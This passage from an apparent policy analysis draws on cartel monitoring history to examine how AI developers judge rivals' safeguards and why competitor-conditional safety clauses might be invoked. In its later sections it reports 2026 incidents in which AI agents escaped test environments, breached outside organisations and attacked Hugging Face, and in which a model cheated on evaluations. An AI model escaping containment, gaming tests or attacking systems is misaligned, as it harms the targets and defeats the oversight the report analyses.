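The railway wars probably had several causes, and the same may be true of any future relaxation of safeguards. A successful release by developer B can both make A suspicious and take customers from A. Cases in which only one of these happens would be the most informative. If A relaxed its safeguards after an outside test made B's look weak, but B's model had attracted few customers, a misreading would be the more likely cause. If B's model was popular and B had published strong evidence of its safeguards, temptation would be more likely.

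### Refiners who investigated before they retaliated

A sugar executive left detailed notes on how his cartel handled suspicion, whereas no record of Fink's deliberations survives. The cartel was the Sugar Institute, a trade association founded in December 1927 by fourteen companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied more than 500 pages of these private notes, which cover meetings from January 1929 to mid-1930. The Institute's members agreed to publish their prices and banned practices that could hide a discount, such as quantity rebates and generous credit, but they did not fix prices directly. The arrangement at least partly worked, since the refiners' margin as a share of the price more than doubled. It lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936.

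A refiner that suspected another could raise the accusation at the weekly meeting, where the accused could reply. Some accusations turned out to be false. One investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show a refiner, Godchaux, selling to a forbidden broker. The note-taker recognised the invoice as part of Godchaux's normal bookkeeping, and the members learned of the mistake. Another investigator had reported a discount on a single barrel of caked sugar as a discount on a much larger quantity of powdered sugar.

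Other disputes were about what the rules meant. The refiner American accused its competitor Federal of secretly cutting prices by loading barges free of charge. Federal replied that "free on board" included loading. Similarly, if two developers disagreed about what "comparable safeguards" means, further tests of their models would not settle the disagreement. They would need a way to agree on the meaning, which the refiners had in their meetings and published interpretations.

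Refiners also cheated. When the Institute uncovered an isolated case, the offender usually confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped, which normally ended the matter. If a refiner persisted or broke a rule openly, the others typically responded in kind. They matched a cut in freight charges, for example, but left their other terms unchanged. They threatened a general breakdown only in the South, where members had broken many rules at once.

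Genesove and Mullin point out that this is the reverse of Green and Porter's solution, in which firms punish the innocent so that nobody cheats. The refiners put up with some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. Genesove and Mullin say that Margaret Levenstein's 1997 study of the bromine industry before the First World War also contradicts the standard theory, because it shows that cartels do not always respond to cheating by returning to competition.

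The refiners also expected advance notice of responses to competition. When the refiner Savannah had to change its terms to meet competition, it first explained its reasons at a meeting, and its later announcements caused no upheaval. When Godchaux retaliated against another refiner, Colonial, by withdrawing permission for an audit of its stocks, the others disapproved and insisted that Godchaux could meet Colonial's competition only in the open. Advance notice made a response less likely to look like a new offence and provoke further retaliation.

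Genesove and Mullin found no sign that such frequent meetings weakened deterrence, though in theory they could have let offenders talk their way out of punishment. The refiners never withdrew the threats recorded in the notes, and nobody suggested meeting less often. But we cannot tell from the notes how many price wars the inquiries prevented, because there was no similar group of refiners without an Institute for comparison.

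### Sales reports, audits and compensation

In the early 1990s, the makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, ran a secret global cartel in which each company's prices and sales were hidden from the others. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the five producers gave each member a sales quota and reported their sales every month to an executive at Ajinomoto, who compiled the figures for quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

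Other cartels had similar systems. Vitamin producers met every quarter to compare market shares with quotas and adjust their sales. The citric acid cartel had independent Swiss auditors check the reported figures. At a meeting in November 1991, its members found that one company had to buy 7,000 tons from another, which it apparently did. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid $4 for every ton above its quota and received $2 for every ton below it.

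These payments were proportional to the excess and did not depend on proof of bad faith. A company that exceeded its quota through luck still compensated the others, and the cartel continued. This is a practical version of the payments between developers discussed earlier, which remove the temptation to lapse and do not require a relaxation phase.

The system is vulnerable because companies have a reason to underreport their sales. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, and another member, Cheil, later said it had given misleading figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz show how a cartel can still obtain honest reports. In their model, the cartel becomes more likely to collapse as total reported sales fall, so a company that hides sales pays less compensation but risks its future profits.

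Some false alarms still occur because honest reports also add up to a low total when demand is weak. The system works only if demand is fairly stable. In a simple version where every level of demand within a range is equally likely, the highest level must be less than three times the lowest with three firms and less than twice the lowest with four. If the firms are patient enough, the chance of a collapse in any one period can be very small.

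### What a developer could copy

A developer could adopt the refiners' inquiry on its own. Before invoking its clause, it would send the rival its evidence and wait a fixed period, say 30 days, for a reply. In the original example, B could have used that time to show A the monitoring that its short system card left out. B would have had to provide evidence that A could check. If B really had lapsed, A would lose some business during the delay, but the delay would not add to the public's risk from A's model.

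Advance notice would also be easy to adopt. OpenAI promises to publicly acknowledge an adjustment to its safeguards but does not say when. It could commit to announcing in advance which release it was responding to, which safeguards it would change and when it would restore them. Rivals would then be less likely to mistake the change for an unprovoked lapse.

One refiner took contract enforcement away from its sales department because it did not trust the sales staff to be impartial. A developer could similarly have people with no responsibility for products assess its rivals' safeguards. The company would still have an interest in the outcome, especially if the chief executive made the final decision, but an executive who disagreed would have to overrule a recorded assessment.

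OpenAI's clause already resembles the refiners' practice of responding in kind, because a rival's lapse in one capability area does not permit adjustments in another. But matching a rival's lapse would make the public less safe, whereas the refiners' matching gave their customers lower prices. A developer would do better to copy only the refiners' gradual escalation, first questioning the rival privately, then publishing its evidence, and then complaining to a regulator.

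Shared figures would require other developers to cooperate, within the limits of competition law. They could report, for example, what share of their models' use they monitor, or how long they take to close a known gap in their filters. However, these figures are harder to check against each other than companies' sales figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that if total demand is known, a false sales report is exposed because the figures do not add up. Safeguards have no such total, since one developer's monitoring does not reduce another's.

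An auditor would therefore matter more for developers than for the citric acid cartel. Even with an auditor, some claims would be hard to verify. Harrington and Skrzypacz observe that a company can prove that it made a sale but not that it didn't make one. Likewise, a developer could show an auditor a training run that it had monitored but would struggle to prove that it had done no unmonitored runs.

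Compensation would be the hardest cartel practice for AI developers to copy. Cartel members could calculate payments from tons sold and disguise them as ordinary trade, but developers would have to agree on a price for a missing safeguard before deciding who owed what.

### Why cartels end, and which cartels economists can study

In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels most often broke up because new competitors entered or members disagreed over how to share the profits, particularly when economic conditions changed. Price wars often arose from bargaining over these shares. Cheating and poor monitoring only occasionally broke up a cartel, so misreading is not the most common reason that cartels fail. A typical cartel lasted about five years, although many collapsed within one year and some survived for decades.

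For safety clauses, the equivalent of entry would be a new developer releasing a powerful model with few safeguards. Established developers could interpret the release correctly and still relax their own safeguards one after another, and better monitoring would not prevent that. The equivalent of a bargaining problem would be a new generation of models that the old safeguards don't suit, so that developers have to work out again what each should do. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to survive if their organisation allowed them to adapt to such changes.

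They also found that successful cartels invested in monitoring, through regular reports or joint sales agencies, and much preferred this to costly punishments such as price wars. This may partly reflect which cartels left evidence behind. Many cartels are secret, and some studies sample only those that prosecutors caught. A cartel that kept monthly sales reports and held regular meetings gave investigators more to find than firms that only watched each other's prices. Those firms are more like AI developers, and they may have had more false alarms than the surviving records suggest. This problem affects the railway cartel and the Sugar Institute less because both operated openly, but two cases are not a representative sample either.

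Cartel members could also measure each other's conduct more precisely than AI developers can. A refiner could compare two prices to the cent once it had uncovered the hidden discounts. Even for the railways, where economists have a rate for every week, the newspaper's reports and Porter's statistical model differ on when the cartel was at war. Nobody has a weekly series for the strength of a developer's safeguards, so a relaxation phase could begin and end without leaving a comparable record.

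## How accurately AI developers can judge a rival's release

Before a developer invokes a competitor-conditional clause, it has to judge whether a rival's model is dangerous and whether the rival's safeguards are good enough. A mistake about either can cause a false alarm or a miss.

Developer A can check some of developer B's safeguards itself, for example by counting how often B's released model refuses dangerous questions. To judge B's misuse monitoring and its oversight of models still in training, A depends on what B publishes, what outside testers find, what employees disclose and what comes out after an accident.

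### Missing documents

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it outperformed some existing models at programming. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. A few weeks earlier, Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without the safety report it had promised in 2023 for major releases (Fortune, 2025). In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details (Nolan, 2025).

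Developers that publish documentation for a release often leave out information a rival would need to judge it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical information in more than 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories were often covered in fewer than half. These gaps do not prove that a safeguard was missing.

An omission is therefore weak evidence. Suppose developers with sound safeguards leave out the relevant information half the time, and developers with poor safeguards 80 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of releases involve a real lapse, an omission raises the probability of a lapse only to

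(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 8 per cent.

Two developers with the Green–Porter example's discount factor of 0.9 and gain of 0.5 could not sustain cooperation using such a signal, because even a permanent relaxation phase after every omission would not quite deter a lapse.

Developers' documentation varied greatly in 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the companies' grades in the two areas that matter most to a rival.

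| Developer | Published safety framework | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes | C+ | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | C+ | B− |
| **Google DeepMind** | Yes | C+ | B− |
| **Meta** | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| **xAI** | Yes | D− | D |
| **Z.ai** | No | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | No | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | No | F | D− |
| **Mistral** | No | F | D− |

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the experts chose their own weights, so the exact grades deserve little trust. (The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table and C+ in its text.) But the gap between the top three and the rest is too wide for the weighting to explain. Rivals can therefore best check the developers that already do the most, while the companies most likely to trigger a clause publish the least. The experts found little or nothing to assess for the companies at the bottom of the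 table, so a developer applying its clause to one of them would have to decide whether that company's safeguards were weak or just poorly reported.

Even a good system card may not cover the product people use. Many companies now sell agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 leading agents reviewed had their own system card. A model that is safe in conversation can behave differently when it controls a browser, and the model's card won't necessarily show this.

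Some information also arrives after the launch. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 evaluations by developers of their own models' social impacts, such as unfair treatment of particular groups. Developers reported 13 per cent of these after release, and the later reports tended to be more thorough. For GPT-3.5, fairness results came a year and a half after release. These evaluations do not cover weapons or hacking, but if safety reporting follows a similar pattern, a rival that judges a model in launch week has less evidence than it would have later.

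### Test results that do not compare

Developers that publish many results may still be measuring different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale. A model can therefore be High by OpenAI's definition without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a threshold category in version 3.0 of its policy, though it still tests for them. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

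Google could release a model that OpenAI would rate High, with lighter safeguards than OpenAI requires, and still fully comply with its own policy. OpenAI would see a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, even though Google considered the release ordinary. Further testing could not resolve this false alarm, because it comes from the difference between the two companies' policies.

Even within one policy, the standard for judging risk may be unclear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for not specifying whether they are assessing how much a model helps a novice or an expert. It also objects that many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with what people could do without AI. With that comparison, each dangerous release makes the next one look more acceptable. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem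 by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

A developer may also label a model "High" because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even if it has not found one. Several developers have warned that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities in their models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as insufficient to rule out any given dangerous capability. Suppose B labels its model High as a precaution and releases it with moderate safeguards, while C releases an equally capable model without a label. A reader of both announcements would suspect B, although B was more candid. If rivals used such labels to justify relaxing their own safeguards, developers would have a reason to stop labeling models High when they are unsure.

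Scores also depend heavily on method. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the lowest and highest figures are more than 18 months of progress apart. A developer whose policy lets it continue unless it has a significant lead could use these figures to conclude that it was well ahead of OpenAI or far behind.

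As the Future of Life Institute notes, the leading developers test unreleased "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer requests that the released product would refuse. This is the right way to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But a rival that mistakes the result for a test of the product will think the safeguards are much worse than they are. A rival could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model lacks dangerous knowledge because it refuses every dangerous question in a test, when it may still be able to answer them.

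None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, on the flagship model under review. These trials are the most direct way to test for the meaningful help to novices that defines OpenAI's High threshold in biology. Almost none of the companies had a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. If testers can't publish the problems they find, rivals don't learn about them from the testing.

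Anterola and colleagues propose a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and multiply the remainder by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if the developer lets people download the model and remove its protections.

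This could help with the earlier disagreement over a biology model available to 400 laboratories. If open access to the model would add $2 billion of expected harm a year, and the factor for restricted access is 0.1, multiplying the two gives $200 million a year. The two reviewers would then disagree about whether 0.1 is right, which is at least a question about evidence.

There is very little such evidence. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative and say the weakest-supported are those for the effect of release conditions, including restricted access. For biology, they consider the evidence too thin to set a threshold. Even their starting point, the total annual cost of cybercrime without AI, has a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

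### What insiders disclose

Employees know about the internal safeguards that outsiders can't test, but their public warnings are often too general to identify a lapse. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) recalls that when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, in part because the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A rival could take either statement as a bad sign, but couldn't learn from it which model lacked which protection.

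A lack of complaints from a company's staff is just as hard to interpret, because it is reassuring only if they could complain safely. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta was enforcing an agreement that prevented someone from criticising the company.

### How long incidents stay hidden

An incident can reveal more about internal safeguards than any document, but usually much later. The table lists four cases from 2026. Where it is uncertain when the developer found out, the table gives the latest possible date.

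| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When rivals could know | Delay for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests** | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| **Incident in a test of Google's Gemini** | May | By September | September, when Google confirmed it | Three to five months |
| **An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal** | 18 June | By 10 September, when it told the government | 10 September at the earliest | At least 12 weeks |
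| **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 20 July | The attack: 16 July. OpenAI's part in it: 20 July at the earliest | At least a week for OpenAI's part |

In the first three cases, the delay was about three months, which is the average gap between major releases for a developer that makes four a year. The developer may therefore have replaced the model by the time a rival hears of a lapse. According to the theory, delays this long make it more tempting to relax safeguards secretly.

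By 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the most systematic comparison of AI developers that summer, Anthropic's models had already breached at least one outside organisation and the Gemini incident had taken place. The comparison left out both because neither company had yet confirmed anything publicly.

Asking a rival for its side of the story, as the sugar refiners did, works only if the rival knows what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI needed four more days to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. If a rival had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its systems were under control, OpenAI could have answered honestly and been wrong. Anthropic may have been in a similar position for a time, because its breaches took place in misconfigured tests.

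Testing OpenAI's products could not have revealed the problem either. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from their test environment, and roughly 95 per cent of them ran an internal research model. Monitoring can help the developer find out sooner. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a new OpenAI system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, but rivals would still have to wait until OpenAI decided to tell them.

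A delay in reporting can hide a lapse while it matters, and it can also cause a false alarm after the developer has fixed the problem. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. The detailed reports on the attack came out eight days later. A competitor relying on those reports alone would have been judging safeguards that OpenAI had already begun to replace.

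None of the four incidents resulted from a decision to lower safeguards. OpenAI's clause leaves open whether such an accident puts a developer below "comparable safeguards."

### What competitors may ask each other

A could settle many of its doubts by asking B directly, but because the two are competitors, this could raise antitrust concerns. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification, but for most others they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that exchanging sensitive information, such as planned release dates or prices, can help companies collude even without a formal agreement.

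Sharing information about threats carries less antitrust risk. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies were unlikely to have antitrust problems if they shared technical details of cyberattacks in a properly designed way. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* extends this reasoning to AI incidents, model weaknesses and defensive techniques. It treats discussions of capabilities, release timing and deployment conditions as riskier.

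A competitor-conditional clause requires the riskier kind of information, because a developer comparing safeguards needs to know what its rival's model can do and on what conditions the rival lets people use it. The risk should be smaller for a model already on sale than for one in development. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in their joint exercise in 2025. OpenAI's clause also covers rivals' unreleased systems, which are the riskiest for it to ask about.

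Officials disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any AI developer that had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

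Felstead agrees that most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge in court, but he expects the uncertainty to deter companies anyway. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve. His argument is convincing for regular exchanges about unreleased models, but it is a poor reason not to ask a rival one question about how it monitors a product it already sells.

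Competition law is also relevant to lowering safeguards. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes that AI developers could face similar accusations if they agreed to leave out safety measures. But if two developers relax their safeguards separately, each after misreading the other, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. Their lawyers may therefore worry less about a cascade of relaxed safeguards than about the developers having the conversation that would prevent it.

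### Safe harbours and common auditors

Several proposals would give developers more legal certainty. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, including data sharing (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for an explicit safe harbour (a category of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge) for AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* proposes general safe harbours for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent, or 25 per cent for research. Those general safe harbours would probably not help the leading AI developers, whose combined share is almost certainly higher.

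Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow legal exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

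| Proposal | How it could improve the signal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **New agency guidance** | Makes routine exchanges about safety less risky | Does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| **Justice Department review of a specific plan** | Lets developers clear one exchange in advance, such as a standard set of questions about monitoring | Developers have to apply for each plan |
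| **Exemption for threat information** | Lets rivals hear of incidents sooner | May not cover ordinary comparisons of safeguards |
| **Wider protection for joint research** | Supports shared tests with comparable results | Current law protects only work under a contract and excludes limits on output |
| **Common auditor** | Gives rivals a verdict without the sensitive details | Promises that link one developer's conduct to another's result may count as a restraint of trade |

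A common auditor would improve the signal's accuracy the most. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If one developer's model fails the auditor's tests, all the developers pause certain work. By contrast, a competitor-conditional clause lets a developer do less for safety when a rival fails.

The scheme is legally doubtful because the promises to pause are linked, so one company's test result limits another's output. An auditor could report only whether each developer's safeguards met a published standard and leave each company to decide alone what to do. That would probably be easier to defend legally. It would also separate news about safeguards from news about capabilities, which can speed up a race. However, the auditor's mistakes would mislead all the rivals at once.

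Congress could avoid the question of agreements between developers by requiring disclosure, since a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with anyone. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, one of its two sponsors was rewriting it to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Reports to the government would help rivals learn sooner only if the government shared the information.

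### Whether false alarms or misses are more likely

When a developer has actually lapsed, the more likely error is probably that rivals miss it. Outsiders cannot see internal safeguards, developers take months to disclose incidents, and outside testers may not be free to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, so a rival may also miss that a model is dangerous. A clause that requires rigorous confirmation makes misses even more likely.

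False alarms are more likely to concern released models, where a short system card, a precautionary label or a test without safeguards can make a careful developer look careless. They can also outnumber misses, even if a careful release is less likely to be misjudged than a lapse, because most releases involve no lapse. Suppose 5 releases in 100 involve a lapse, and rivals detect 40 per cent of lapses but mistake 5 per cent of careful releases for lapses. They then catch two lapses, miss three and raise almost five false alarms, so about 70 per cent of their alarms are false.

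These rates are assumptions, and little data exists to replace them. In all four incidents of 2026, rivals were at first unaware that anything was wrong with the developer concerned, but that is true of any incident that becomes public late. The list omits lapses that never became public. False alarms are even less likely to be recorded, because a developer that wrongly suspects a rival and later drops the suspicion has no reason to announce it. Nobody appears to have compared rivals' first impressions of a set of releases with what they later learned.

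Such a study would be worth doing, but it would need many releases. Suppose researchers examined 20 releases by developers that had kept their safeguards and found that rivals had wrongly suspected two. The estimated false-alarm rate would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 32 per cent. The developers in the Green–Porter example would have their safeguards relaxed about 2 per cent of the time if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and could not cooperate at all if it were at the top. One developer making four major releases a year would take five years to produce 20 such releases.

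## Pretexts, and how developers have responded to rivals' lapses

When everyone knows that developers often misjudge each other's releases, a developer that already wanted to relax its safeguards can claim that it honestly misread a rival's release. Outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise.

### How noise hides a pretext

Bayes' rule gives the size of this protection. Suppose one developer in five is opportunistic and invokes its clause in 30 per cent of periods, whatever its rivals have done. The others are honest, and each invokes its clause by mistake in 5 per cent of periods. When a developer invokes its clause, the probability that it is opportunistic is

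(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60 per cent.

A regulator that treated every invocation as a pretext would misjudge an honest developer four times in ten. If clearer criteria reduced honest mistakes to 1 per cent of periods, the probability that an invocation was a pretext would rise to 88 per cent. Clearer criteria would therefore make pretexts easier to identify, as well as preventing errors.

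Real lapses also make opportunists somewhat harder to identify, because honest developers invoke their clauses in response to them. If honest developers do so correctly in another 2 per cent of periods, the two probabilities drop to 52 and 71 per cent.

An opportunist would probably adapt. Suppose regulators investigate once they think an invocation is more likely to be a pretext than an honest mistake. Again ignoring real lapses, the opportunist can invoke its clause without being investigated in up to 20 per cent of periods if honest developers err in 5 per cent, but in only 4 per cent if they err in 1 per cent. Clearer criteria would then make pretexts rarer by reducing honest mistakes, even if nobody exposed a pretext.

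If honest mistakes are independent, a second invocation by the same developer raises the probability from 60 to 90 per cent. They may not be independent, since a company with poor testers could misread its rivals repeatedly.

### Marks of a pretext

Outsiders can also look at how a developer went about relaxing its safeguards. None of the marks in the table is conclusive.

| Mark | Why it suggests a pretext | Possible innocent explanation |
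|---|---|---|
| **The developer planned the relaxation before the rival's release** | The release cannot have caused the decision | It had prepared for several possible releases |
| **It publishes no evidence of the rival's lapse** | An honest developer can usually show what it relied on | The evidence would help attackers or expose a source |
| **It changes safeguards in unrelated areas** | A rival's weak cybersecurity safeguards do not justify weaker biology safeguards | One filter covers both areas |
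| **It never asked the rival for an explanation** | Asking is an easy way to rule out a mistake | Its lawyers advised against contact |
| **It stays relaxed after the rival proves that it complied** | The stated reason no longer exists | Restoring the safeguards takes time |

How strongly a sign suggests a pretext depends on how often honest developers also show it. If 70 per cent of opportunistic appeals to a rival's lapse and 20 per cent of honest ones come without published evidence, a lack of evidence raises the probability of a pretext from 60 to 84 per cent. Published evidence lowers it to 36 per cent, but the reduction is smaller once opportunists learn to publish something plausible.

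The strongest sign of a pretext is that the developer planned to relax its safeguards before the rival's release, but the date of the plan is also the hardest sign to observe from outside. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators with employee-like access check whether developers keep their safety commitments. Evaluators who could read planning documents could see whether a relaxation was already under way when the rival released its model. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote in December 2026 that the labs were letting evaluators in without the full access the labs had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the banking supervisors Amodei takes as his model are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.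 An evaluator who found a pretext could report it but could not make the developer restore its safeguards.

### No known invocation

No developer appears to have formally invoked a competitor-conditional clause by early December 2026. OpenAI's clause attracted press attention when it came out, and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked it to the growing pressure on developers to release models quickly, but there seem to be no later reports of OpenAI using it. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so any use of the clause should eventually become known, but it has set no deadline for doing so.

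This silence is mildly reassuring. The clause has been in force for three full periods, at two periods a year. Over that time, the opportunist in the example would have had a 34 per cent chance of never using it, and an honest developer an 86 per cent chance. The fact that it has not been used therefore lowers the probability that a developer is opportunistic from 20 to 9 per cent.

The calculation may be wrong to assume that an opportunist would need the clause. A developer can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up its pledge to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's reasoning concerned what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place. This argument was about competition in general, so Anthropic did not have to show that any particular rival had done something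 wrong. OpenAI can also consider rivals in its ordinary release decisions. Both routes involve fewer conditions than the clause, so counting how often the clause is invoked will understate how much rivals affect safeguards.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

No developer is known to have used such a clause, but the summer of 2026 showed how developers react to bad news about each other. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed between 21 July and 5 August that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Google made a similar disclosure in September. A developer playing tit-for-tat would have responded by relaxing its own safeguards. None announced doing so, and most announced tighter safeguards.

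OpenAI had begun to slow down before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided one by one which could resume. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused parts of its work on the model.

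By 18 August OpenAI had also gone two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results, and did not mention any rival's conduct.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a few days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in arguing that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

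Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This reverses the reasoning of a competitor-conditional clause by treating a rival's failure as a reason for more caution. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did, and Altman promised within days that OpenAI would match this. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman expected the greater emphasis on safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

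On 15 September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, so he was not opposing all delays.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another incident with one of its own agents. On 28 September news emerged that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its own researchers had raised safety concerns about. The training pause did not last, and Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI announced still more powerful models in the following months.

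On 30 November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. More than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. The same day, OpenAI published its proposal for common safety standards.

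### Rivals, failures or politics

Developers had several reasons to act, and their public statements only partly show which ones influenced them. The table gives a judgement of how well each explanation fits.

| Step | The developer's own failure | A rival's conduct | Political or public pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's pauses in July and August** | Strong | Weak | Possible |
| **Anthropic's halted evaluations** | Strong | Possible | Possible |
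| **OpenAI's pledge on evaluators** | Possible | Strong | Possible |
| **OpenAI's September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra** | Strong | Weak | Possible |
| **Anthropic's delay in November** | Weak | Possible | Possible |

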